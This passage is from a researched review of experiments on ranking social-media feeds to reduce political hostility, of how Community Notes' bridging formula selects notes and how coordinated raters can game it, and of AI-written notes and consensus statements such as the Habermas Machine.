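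On average, one group saw about 15 fewer flagged posts a day and the other saw about 4 more, yet their feelings shifted by similar amounts. The added posts came from the 100 with the highest scores, so they may have been nastier than the ones people usually saw. Alternatively, the true effects may differ, since the intervals are wide enough to allow for a large difference.

Short surveys inside the feed also showed changes in mood. People with fewer flagged posts rated their anger 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and people with more rated it 5 points higher. Sadness moved in the same directions by about 4 points. The final survey showed no significant difference in emotions over the previous week. Although people with fewer flagged posts felt slightly warmer towards their opponents, the researchers found no significant change in support for political violence, attachment to democratic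 rules or the other attitudes behind the eight questions after correcting for multiple tests.

This experiment probably found an effect when those on Facebook and Instagram did not partly because there was more to change. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes another experiment in the Meta series, which cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% and had no measurable effect on attitudes. Average users were already seeing little from those sources. Piccardi and colleagues changed a tenth of the feed, and they admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened.

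They also surveyed people the day after the treatment ended, whereas the Meta experiments lasted months. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the effects might fade or compound over time (*Algorithms really do create political polarization*).

### What hostile posts did for engagement

The researchers also used the first three days to compare how often people reacted to different kinds of posts. This comparison was exploratory, meaning they had not planned it as a test.

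| Posts viewed for at least a second | Liked | Reposted |
|---|---|---|
| Not political | 4.3% | 0.48% |
| Political, not flagged | 5.2% | 0.67% |
| Political, flagged | 4.6% | 0.66% |

Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more reactions than milder political posts. If that holds generally, a ranking based on likes and reposts would amplify hostility mainly by amplifying political posts. A platform could then also demote the hostile third of political posts without losing many reactions.

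This comparison leaves out replies, which X weighted far more heavily than likes. It also covers only posts that X had already chosen for each viewer, so the milder posts in it may have been unusually appealing.

The effect on total use is less clear. In the 2024 version of the paper, people shown fewer flagged posts spent 42 minutes a day on X and their control group spent 47, a difference that chance could explain. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version in *Science* reports that people shown fewer flagged posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The two reports on likes may be compatible, because the 2024 version tested likes as a share of posts viewed, and someone who spends less time on X can give fewer likes in total while liking the same share of posts.

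Less time on X would also be consistent with an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which hiding toxic posts led people to use the platforms less. Hostile posts may keep people scrolling even when they don't click on anything.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge applied the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X, using a browser extension that could also add and delete posts. Stray and colleagues ran it from September 2024 to February 2025 with a control group and five alternative rankers, each assigned to between 1,300 and 1,450 people. Two of the rankers used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit that detect qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning in a post's wording. Jigsaw calls these qualities "bridging", but the classifiers don't measure whether people on both sides approve of a post.

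| Ranker | What it did | Polarization, SD | User experience, SD | Time on X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with constructive wording | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
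| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Inserted posts from credible news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

(An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.)

The 0.03 SD reduction in the index of affective polarization (0.027 before rounding) comes from the main planned analysis, which pooled all five rankers. The index combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The thermometer gap averaged about 40 degrees. It fell by 1.5 degrees, which is not quite statistically significant on its own (95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.0 to a rise of 0.1).

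About half of the reduction in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Some readers won't count that as an improvement. It also complicates Stray and colleagues' comparison with Piccardi's study, where the 2.1-degree change came entirely from people feeling warmer towards the other side.

Polarization was one of ten primary outcomes. With a strict correction for testing ten outcomes, the pooled effect on polarization would no longer be significant, but the pooled decline in user experience (0.038 SD) would still be. That correction may be too strict, because four of the five rankers were designed specifically to reduce polarization and all five estimates are in the same direction. General trust in other people also rose slightly, by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

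A platform cannot use the pooled figure to choose which ranker to adopt. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, acknowledges that the study was too small to tell the rankers apart. For example, Diverse Approval's interval runs from about −0.05 to +0.02 SD, which includes the estimate for Add News.

### Predicted approval from both parties

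Diverse Approval is the ranker closest to rewarding broad agreement. Its designers collected recent posts from sources including news outlets with little political slant, civic organizations, state governors and members of Congress. GPT-4o mini then scored each post from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Democrat would find it, and again for an average Republican. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3, and the lower score determined its priority. If politics made up less than 15% of a batch, the ranker added posts that qualified.

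Reordering the feed had no significant effect on polarization. Participants averaged only three minutes a day on X on their computers, and this fell by about half a minute, or 17%. Time on Facebook and Reddit did not change significantly.

This result is discouraging for predicted agreement, but it is only weak evidence against agreement itself. No actual Republicans or Democrats rated these posts, and the team did not systematically check the model's scores against people's opinions. GPT-4o mini may have been wrong that the posts would appeal to both parties. Or its predictions may have been right and the posts bland, since a score of 3 from each side indicates little enthusiasm. Asking a few hundred people from each party to rate a sample of the posts would show which explanation is correct. Systems such as Community Notes start from the ratings of real people who disagree, so this experiment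 provides little evidence about them.

### Credible news

Add News comes closest to rewarding accuracy, but it relied on the reliability of outlets and did not check individual claims. NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, two rating services, list its outlets as highly reliable. A quarter of the posts it added came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the centre. It could add up to 15% to what a person saw and removed nothing, so any false posts already in the feed stayed there.

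Add News reduced polarization by 0.044 SD, the largest estimate of the five, but did not make people better informed. In each survey, participants read five recent headlines, two or three of which the researchers had altered, and judged which were true. The estimated effect of Add News on this test was slightly negative, and the confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about 0.04 SD.

The way the ranker chose stories may explain this. It picked news similar to what each person had already been seeing, so a basketball fan may have got a reliable report on basketball. The quiz covered the top political stories, which many people would have heard about anyway. A fairer test would cover the stories the ranker had inserted. Until someone runs that test, there is little reason to assume that more credible news in a feed gives people more accurate beliefs.

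People with Add News also reported worse experiences, by 0.068 SD. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news can put people in a bad mood. The questions may add to the effect. One was whether people had recently seen content they would "consider bad for the world". Someone who had read an accurate report about a war might well say yes without wishing they hadn't seen it.

### Time on each platform

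Stray and colleagues report that, across the rankers, daily time fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7%) on Facebook and 0.20 minutes (about 11%) on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%) on X. Engagement therefore fell on two of the three platforms, as Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible*, a newsletter reply to the study, although the paper's title says that the rankers reduced polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". A company in Facebook's position would regard a 7% loss of time as a sacrifice.

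The gain on X also looks less reliable on inspection. The pooled time figures are almost identical, to the third decimal place, to those for the two Uprank rankers alone, probably because those two started in early September and the other three in October. The analysis compares people only with others at the same stage on the same date, and the researchers counted most of the control group's days from September, so the later rankers had hardly anyone to be compared with. A plain average of the five rankers gives a gain on X of 0.13 minutes, not 0.32.

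The paper also calculates the uncertainty in the time figures with a method suited to long daily series, although it groups the survey data by person. Because the researchers randomized people rather than days, the usual check would be to group the time data by person too, which might widen the intervals considerably.

If the gain on X is real, nobody knows why it happened. Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief. But the ranker with the largest gain on X did not significantly improve people's reported experience, and Piccardi's participants seem to have used X less when it became less hostile. The Challenging Stereotypes ranker fits Stafford's explanation even worse, because people who had it spent more time on X and reacted to more posts there but reported worse experiences across the three platforms.

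Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had the best combination of results. It lowered polarization without significantly worsening user experience, and people spent more time on X, though less on Facebook and Reddit. It would be the natural choice to test again, by itself and with several thousand people.

### Who took part, and on which devices

Of 17,095 people who installed the Challenge's extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and stayed in the analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout was about equal in every group, which helps keep the comparison between groups fair. But the participants may not be typical, since the team had to approach more than 250,000 people to recruit them, and 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. The final survey was in January, three to four months after the rankers started, although feeds stayed altered for longer.

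Neither extension could change feeds in phone apps. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants to use X only in a browser, but people in the Challenge could do most of their scrolling on a phone, with the ordinary ranking. Most studies of this kind have the same limit. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), for example, followed 664 desktop users. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed on every device.

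They also expect that journalists and politicians would write more constructively if ranking rewarded it, but neither experiment could test this. This prediction is less certain because a ranker that rewards compassionate wording might encourage insincere compassion, much as X's ranking encouraged posts that fish for replies.

### Who sets the criteria

A language model applies whatever definition the researchers give it, and some of the definitions were broad. Piccardi's instructions for "biased evaluation of politicized facts" included posts that discuss a controversial issue "with a certain political stance", which could describe any ordinary political argument, including a correct one. Because a post needed four yeses to be flagged, one broad question couldn't flag it alone, but a true and angry post about an opponent's misconduct might still reach four. GPT-3.5 flagged 34% of the political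 posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. Republicans' feeds may have been more hostile, or the model may have judged one side's posts more harshly. People from both parties would have to label the same posts to find out.

The classifiers also made more obvious mistakes. Before the experiment, the Challenge's team dropped a Jigsaw classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to comment length, and others for profanity and flirtation because they flagged constructive posts. Such random errors make a ranker less effective. Errors that fall mainly on one party are worse because they would look like political bias to the people affected, and in practice would be. Both teams used models that are now several generations old. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but they could not resolve disagreements over definitions.

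Chenyan Jia, a co-author of Piccardi's study, told Northeastern University that the team demoted posts rather than removing them because "there might be censorship concerns". The distinction matters in principle because users could still find a demoted post, but most would not see one 200 places down, as the 91% drop in exposure shows.

The Challenge let more people choose the criteria. Its organizers received 21 entries, judges picked eight finalists, and the experiment tested three rankers from the competition. The researchers chose the two Uprank rankers themselves, and Jigsaw, which had built the classifiers, helped pay for testing them. All of these people were specialists, and Add News also relied on the judgment of two rating companies.

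Users could instead choose their own feeds. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) presents Piccardi's method as a step towards that, and members of the Challenge's team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people on Bluesky pick or design such feeds. Letting users choose would remove most of the worry about censorship, but the people who choose a calmer feed may not be the ones who see the most hostility. The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences was less hostile mainly because it dropped opponents' tweets and attacks on the reader's own side. Many people who set their own criteria might likewise build a feed that is more pleasant for them but just as unfair to the other party.

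## Ranking by agreement across political divides

Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from both sides of a political divide, whereas a feed that users design for themselves can leave out the other side. In the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good for Democracy?*, the technologist Aviv Ovadya called engagement-based ranking "centrifugal", because it drives groups apart, and bridging-based ranking "centripetal". Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) developed the proposal for platforms and governments. Ovadya and Luke Thorburn write in *Bridging Systems* that ranking more for bridging means, by definition, ranking less for engagement, but that how far the two goals conflict is an open question.

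In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022), an early critic, described the proposal as favouring content that reduces "algorithmically inferred" divisions. One difficulty is that an algorithm has to work out who disagrees with whom before it can reward agreement between them. Community Notes on X works this out from ratings alone. It applies bridging to the notes beneath posts, not to the order of the feed.

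### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that Twitter's staff designed for the system, which was then called Birdwatch. It predicts each rating as a sum:

rating(u, n) ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

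Here u is the rater and n is the note. The first term, μ (mu), is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful. The rater's intercept, i_u, is how much more lenient this rater is than others. The rater's factor, f_u, and the note's factor, f_n, place the rater and the note on a scale that runs from one viewpoint to its opposite. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. X judges the note by its intercept, i_n, which is the support that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain.

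The program searches for the values of all these terms that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings. Raters who consistently approve of the same notes and reject the same others end up near the same end of the scale, though nobody tells the program which raters are Democrats.

For example, suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient (so i_u is zero), and 80 raters have a factor of +1 and 20 a factor of −1. All 80 approve of Note A and none of the 20 do. The predicted rating should then be 1 for the first group and 0 for the second:

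0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

Solving these gives an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5. In each group, 70% approve of Note B, so both of its equations equal 0.7, which gives a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.5.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 80 | 100% | 70% |
| Approval among the 20 | 0% | 70% |
| Overall approval | 80% | 70% |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
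| Note intercept | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Note A would rank first by vote count, but only Note B reaches the intercept threshold of 0.40 and is shown. In this example, the intercept is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus 0.2, so the group of 20 raters counts as much as the group of 80. The rule does not require a majority in both groups, though. A note approved by everyone in one group and 20% of the other would just reach the threshold.

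The example leaves out regularization, a penalty that keeps the estimates small unless the ratings strongly support larger ones. The penalty on intercepts is five times that on factors, so when either viewpoint or quality could explain a note's support, the model mostly credits viewpoint. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness:

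i_n ≈ r × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings and r is what the intercept would be without the penalty. With r at 0.5, Note B would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. With 20 ratings, it would score 0.34 and stay hidden, even though its raters were just as favourable.

Laprevotte also sets out X's current rules. The main scorer requires a note to have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, so Note A would fail on both counts. It also applies other checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X then waits 30 to 60 minutes before showing the note, and can still stop showing it until two weeks after it was written. Since November 2025, a second model, the Gaussian scorer, has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

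### From majority vote to bridging

Until the end of February 2022, the system selected notes that at least 84% of raters called helpful. Wojcik and colleagues compared this rule with bridging in a survey experiment that showed Twitter users potentially misleading tweets with or without a note. In December 2021, notes chosen by the bridging formula made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. Republicans rated the bridging notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by the comparison methods, while Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

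The 41% figure is probably too high. Twitter used this survey to choose among several candidate formulas, and the formula that scores best in such a comparison usually does so partly by chance. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between the parties. The notes made people less likely to agree with the tweets' claims but, oddly, hardly changed how accurate they thought the tweets were. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some readers call a tweet accurate because it seems to express a larger truth.

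Twitter also randomly showed or hid notes on posts during normal use. People who could see a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

The new rule may have changed the raters as well. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Raters' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people who took part in both periods. A measure of how cleanly raters split into opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But people judged each other's notes more harshly, with the share of negative interactions rising from 32% to 39%.

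X had told raters about the change in a banner, so they may have adapted to it. But Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, and the war gave people a new subject that did not divide Americans in the usual way. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the raters' adaptation from the effect of the war. There is also little evidence here that the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators gave higher average scores to notes from the later period, but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference could easily be due to chance.

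### Accuracy, resharing and delay

The notes that X publishes seem to be mostly accurate. Laprevotte's review of earlier research cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on Covid-19 vaccines to be accurate, and another that found notes and professional fact-checks agreed far more often than they disagreed. Notes on vaccines are easier to get right because their writers can link to large trials and official guidance. Someone writing a note about what a politician meant by an ambiguous remark has no comparable evidence to cite.

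Notes also reduce sharing once they appear. Laprevotte cites three studies estimating that reshares of misleading posts fell by 45–62%. That is a larger drop than in Twitter's 2022 experiment, which measured only the effect on each person's own sharing. The difference may be because when one person doesn't share a post, fewer of their followers see it and pass it on.

But notes arrive late. They appear on average 26 hours after the post, according to Bertani and colleagues, whereas half of a post's reposts come within about six hours. One reason, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), is that a note has to wait for raters with sufficiently different views. Laprevotte reports that about 80% of a post's engagement typically happens before its note appears. If a post would have had 1,000 reshares and a note halves those that come after the first 800, the note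 prevents 100 reshares, or 10% of the total. This helps explain how notes can have a large effect on the posts that carry them even though, as another study in Laprevotte's review found, the programme's roll-out reduced overall engagement with misinformation only a little.

### Why most notes never appear

X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, or 11%. That figure doesn't measure how much misinformation goes uncorrected, because some notes shouldn't be published and several people may write notes on the same post. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. In 74% of cases, no user saw the note.

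Journalists have also examined Community Notes using claims that professionals had already checked. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a similar check by NewsGuard before the November midterm elections.

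| Starting point | Share with a visible note | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with any proposed note | about 13% | Bertani and colleagues |
| Misleading posts on X with an accurate proposed note | 26% | Oversight Board |
| Posts on X that AFP had fact-checked | 20.5% | Mantzarlis |
| False posts on X about the midterms | 6.9% | The Straits Times |

The low figure for the midterms would make sense if election claims divide raters more than most claims do. But notes also fail to appear because they get too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every check in the main scorer except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would have passed with more ratings that were equally favourable. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

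This shortage is getting worse. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford found that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly fallen since May 2024, and warned that people may stop writing notes if nobody sees them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew by a factor of 1.59 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. Together, these figures suggest that the total number of ratings hardly changed (1.59 × 0.65 = 1.03). X now lets AI programs write notes, which adds to the number that people have to rate.

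Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X published earlier. Applied to past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. X asks some people to rate randomly chosen notes, and they rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes published only under X's own rules. So X could probably publish many more notes without annoying its raters. Helpfulness ratings can't establish whether the added notes are equally accurate.

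### Meta's version

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and introduce notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It built the system from X's published algorithm. By September 2025 Meta had published 6% of more than 15,000 proposed notes, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*.

The programme has since grown to 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026, according to Meta figures reported in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). Meta is now testing the system in 16 Latin American countries.

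Meta told Mantzarlis that it puts notes on twice as many posts a day as it labelled under its American fact-checking programme. Yet Mantzarlis found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP had fact-checked. Both figures can be right if volunteers and professionals choose different posts. Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms for *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. About a quarter were about American politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not let its fact-checkers label, but many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context.

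Mündges also points out that fact-checkers' labels spread automatically to copies of the same claim. In the European Union, Meta attached these labels to about 49 million pieces of content in 2025. A note applies to a single post, so if a hundred pages publish the same invented story, volunteers have to write and approve a hundred notes. Meta also used to reduce the reach of posts that fact-checkers rated false, but it does not do this for posts with notes.

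Outsiders cannot yet check how well Meta's version bridges divides. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release data comparable to X's, including the ratings of each note, but as of November 2026 it had published only a page of recent helpful notes. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context, while the Board has urged it to keep professional fact-checkers too.

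### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

The formula uses no information about the facts, so Note B could be false. Whether agreement indicates accuracy depends on why people agree.

Agreement between two political sides is most informative when they make different mistakes. Suppose half of all proposed notes are accurate, and each side approves of 70% of accurate notes and 30% of inaccurate ones. A note that one side approves of is then 70% likely to be accurate. If the sides make their mistakes independently, both will approve of 49% of the accurate notes and 9% of the inaccurate ones, so a note that both approve of is 84% likely to be accurate. If they always make the same mistakes, a note that both approve of is still only 70% likely to be accurate.

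Raters with opposite biases can be even more useful than raters who make independent mistakes. Republicans have a motive to reject a note that corrects a Republican senator, so their approval is better evidence that the note is accurate than approval from Democrats, who might like it even if it were wrong.

Ranking by agreement across divides fails when the groups share the same error. The Oversight Board is particularly concerned about groups that disagree on most things but share a prejudice against a minority. Their shared hostility could count as agreement across a divide and get a false note published, especially if few members of the minority take part. A group of South Asian organizations gave the Board some evidence that this had happened on X in India. The Board considered the evidence limited but the risk plausible enough for Meta to investigate.

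A falsehood that only one side believes causes the opposite problem. Note A might be a smear that the 80 enjoyed, or an accurate correction of something the 20 wrongly believe. The ratings are identical in both cases, so no rule based only on them can publish the correction and hide the smear. Mündges calls this a veto for partisans. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) similarly warns that bridging may neglect verifiable claims that remain contentious.

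Agreement on a note is therefore much stronger evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error. The studies of accuracy fit this pattern. Experts mostly approve of the notes that X publishes, but in the Oversight Board's example, X left most of the accurate notes unpublished.

The method also relies on finding the right divide. The formula has a single scale of viewpoints, which reflects whatever best explains past ratings. An expert told the Board that in some country this might be people's attitude to memes or to a football star. A note could then win approval from both the star's fans and his critics while appealing to supporters of only one political party. Experts told the Board that there is no technical obstacle to X's algorithm using several scales at once. In 2022 Twitter's staff found that a second scale barely improved the predictions, but they had data from only a few thousand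 American raters.

Some of the accuracy of notes on X comes from professional fact-checkers. The Oversight Board points out that they are among the sources the notes cite most often. If platforms stop paying for fact-checks, volunteers may have fewer reliable sources to link to, and raters will have less to check a note against.

### Coordinated raters

Giving the smaller side as much weight as the larger one protects it from being outvoted, but also gives a few accounts on that side a lot of power. In the worked example, 14 of the 20 raters on the smaller side approve of Note B. If nine more people with a history of rating like those 20 reject it, approval on that side falls to 14 out of 29, the intercept drops to 0.39 and the note disappears. Nine rejections from the larger side would only have lowered the intercept to 0.46.

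People can also fake agreement. If five people built up a history of rating like the 20 and then approved of Note A, approval on that side would rise to 20% and the intercept to 0.40, so the one-sided note would count as a bridging one.

The penalty and X's other checks make the second trick harder in practice. Under the existing rules, a single established account in Laprevotte's tests could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could get only 4% of their targets published. The proposed new rule cuts suppression to 6% but raises promotion to 18%. Publishing notes on less evidence is bound to make promotion somewhat easier.

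People have tried to coordinate ratings of notes on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a conspiracy-minded account, Shadow of Ezra, which asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote down a note on one of its posts. The note had been rated helpful within about three hours, but lost that status about a day later. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests that the appeal may have worked, although a note can also lose its status when ordinary raters see it. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had detected no such gaming of its own system, but nobody outside the company can test that claim without the ratings.

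### What defenders reply

In the interview *The Making of Community Notes*, the Community Notes team makes the case for bridging by saying that people who have often disagreed tend to find the same note helpful only when it is very accurate. The studies of published notes broadly support this, but it does not resolve the complaint that some accurate notes stay hidden.

They answer that complaint by saying that a note without bridging agreement is of limited use, because it may not change anyone's mind. Twitter's own survey gives some reason to doubt this. Notes chosen by the old 84% rule had a smaller effect than the bridging notes, but they still made readers 22% less likely to agree with misleading tweets. Many readers of a post are also less committed than the people who volunteer to rate notes about it. Researchers could test this claim directly by showing readers from both parties accurate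 notes that failed to win agreement, then asking what they believe.

A better defence is that the system hides good notes to avoid publishing bad ones. Wojcik and colleagues deliberately accepted this trade-off because a bad note would damage the system's reputation. Professional fact-checkers already have that problem. Bertani and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, and Republicans were much more likely to think so. If people on both sides trust notes because each one must win approval from raters on both sides, lowering the bar could reduce that trust. This justifies hiding notes that divide raters, but it is a weaker reason to hide notes that too few people rated.

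The team also suggests that when a note fails, someone could write a better one. They say notes do appear on very polarizing subjects, often to correct something objective, such as an old bombing video presented as new. Neutral wording and a link to the original video might well win over both sides there. Winning both over is harder when one side rejects the fact itself. A note on a false claim of election fraud might gain approval by linking to the official count without stating that the claim is false, but then the correction would be weaker, even though more people would see it.

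## AI-written notes and statements that seek agreement from both sides

The Community Notes team says that if a note fails to win over both sides, someone can write a better one. A language model can write a hundred drafts, which lets a system search for wording that both sides will accept. People rate the drafts, or a second model predicts how they would, and the system keeps the one with the broadest support.

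In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) tried this on posts where volunteers had proposed notes but none had won enough support to appear. For each post, GPT-4o mini combined the proposed notes into 100 drafts. A second model, trained on 2.1 million real ratings, predicted how a random sample of raters would judge each one. The researchers ran the predictions through the Community Notes formula and kept the top-scoring draft, provided it used neutral language and added no new links.

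One post said that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. Volunteers had written that he lacked the authority, that he wasn't going to do it, and that his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The combined note, or Supernote, kept the points about authority and credit reports and left out the prediction that he wouldn't do it. It also cited a Supreme Court ruling on student loans as showing that Biden could not cancel medical debt, which is an inference from a different case. The system checked that links worked, but not that the linked pages supported the claims.

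In a blind comparison, 42 Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. A second group preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen draft 61.5% of the time. Predicting raters' reactions therefore helped, but part of the advantage probably came from combining the notes. The researchers had picked only posts where their model predicted that the Supernote would win and pass the 0.40 threshold for publication. When scored from participants' ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24. Each note had only about five ratings, and the formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, so it is unclear how many would have appeared on X.

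### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment with this procedure was about political opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a Google DeepMind system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people debating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

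Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted group statements from these opinions. Another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used those predictions to hold a simulated election. Members then ranked the leading statements, criticized the winner in private and ranked a set of revised versions. A round took about 15 minutes.

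To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random as mediator. These amateur mediators had brief training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words compared with 105. Participants gave longer statements higher ratings, but they still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

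Members preferred the revised statements to the initial ones 64–68% of the time. In a further experiment, people ranked revisions higher when the machine had been given their critiques than when it had not. The human mediators had no chance to revise their statements, so the 56% figure applies only to first attempts.

Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the share of members on one side of a question minus the share on the other. If a group of five goes from 3–2 to 4–1, its agreement rises from 20 points to 60, although only one person has changed sides. The remaining dissenter may be as unhappy as before. Support for the majority position grew. The machine worked minority critiques into its revisions, but outside judges found it no better than the human mediators at including the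 minority view.

Tessler and colleagues replicated their own results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample, but this was not a test by a separate team. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts their results with a less favourable study, in which 1,850 Germans judged how useful AI would be for six deliberation tasks. The participants saw no AI statements, so the study measured attitudes to using AI for deliberation rather than how well it works.

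Some critics object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of target and voting rule already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. That concern is fair when people write to a machine instead of talking to each other.

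A later paper on the Habermas Machine, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), makes a more modest claim for the statements. It defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. By that definition, a group's endorsement of a statement is useful for deciding what to negotiate next but is weak evidence that the statement is true.

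*Habermolt* (2026) extends this idea by giving each user an AI representative that writes and ranks statements for them, because people have limited time to read and reply. Whether this works depends on how faithfully the representatives imitate people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of language models the answers that members of 100 human groups had before discussing a logic puzzle. In the two fairest comparisons, the models reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. Whether the models reached consensus was also unrelated to whether the group was right.

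### AI writers on Community Notes

People still rate the notes on X. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a paper with co-authors from X, proposed that people and language models should both write notes, that only people should rate them, and that the ratings should train the models. X announced a pilot on 1 July 2025, according to The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025), and admitted the first AI writer that September.

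Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can apply to run an AI writer for Community Notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the staff who run the system, describes the entry test. X looks at the applicant's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a check for abuse. A model also predicts whether raters would find the notes relevant and free of opinion. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

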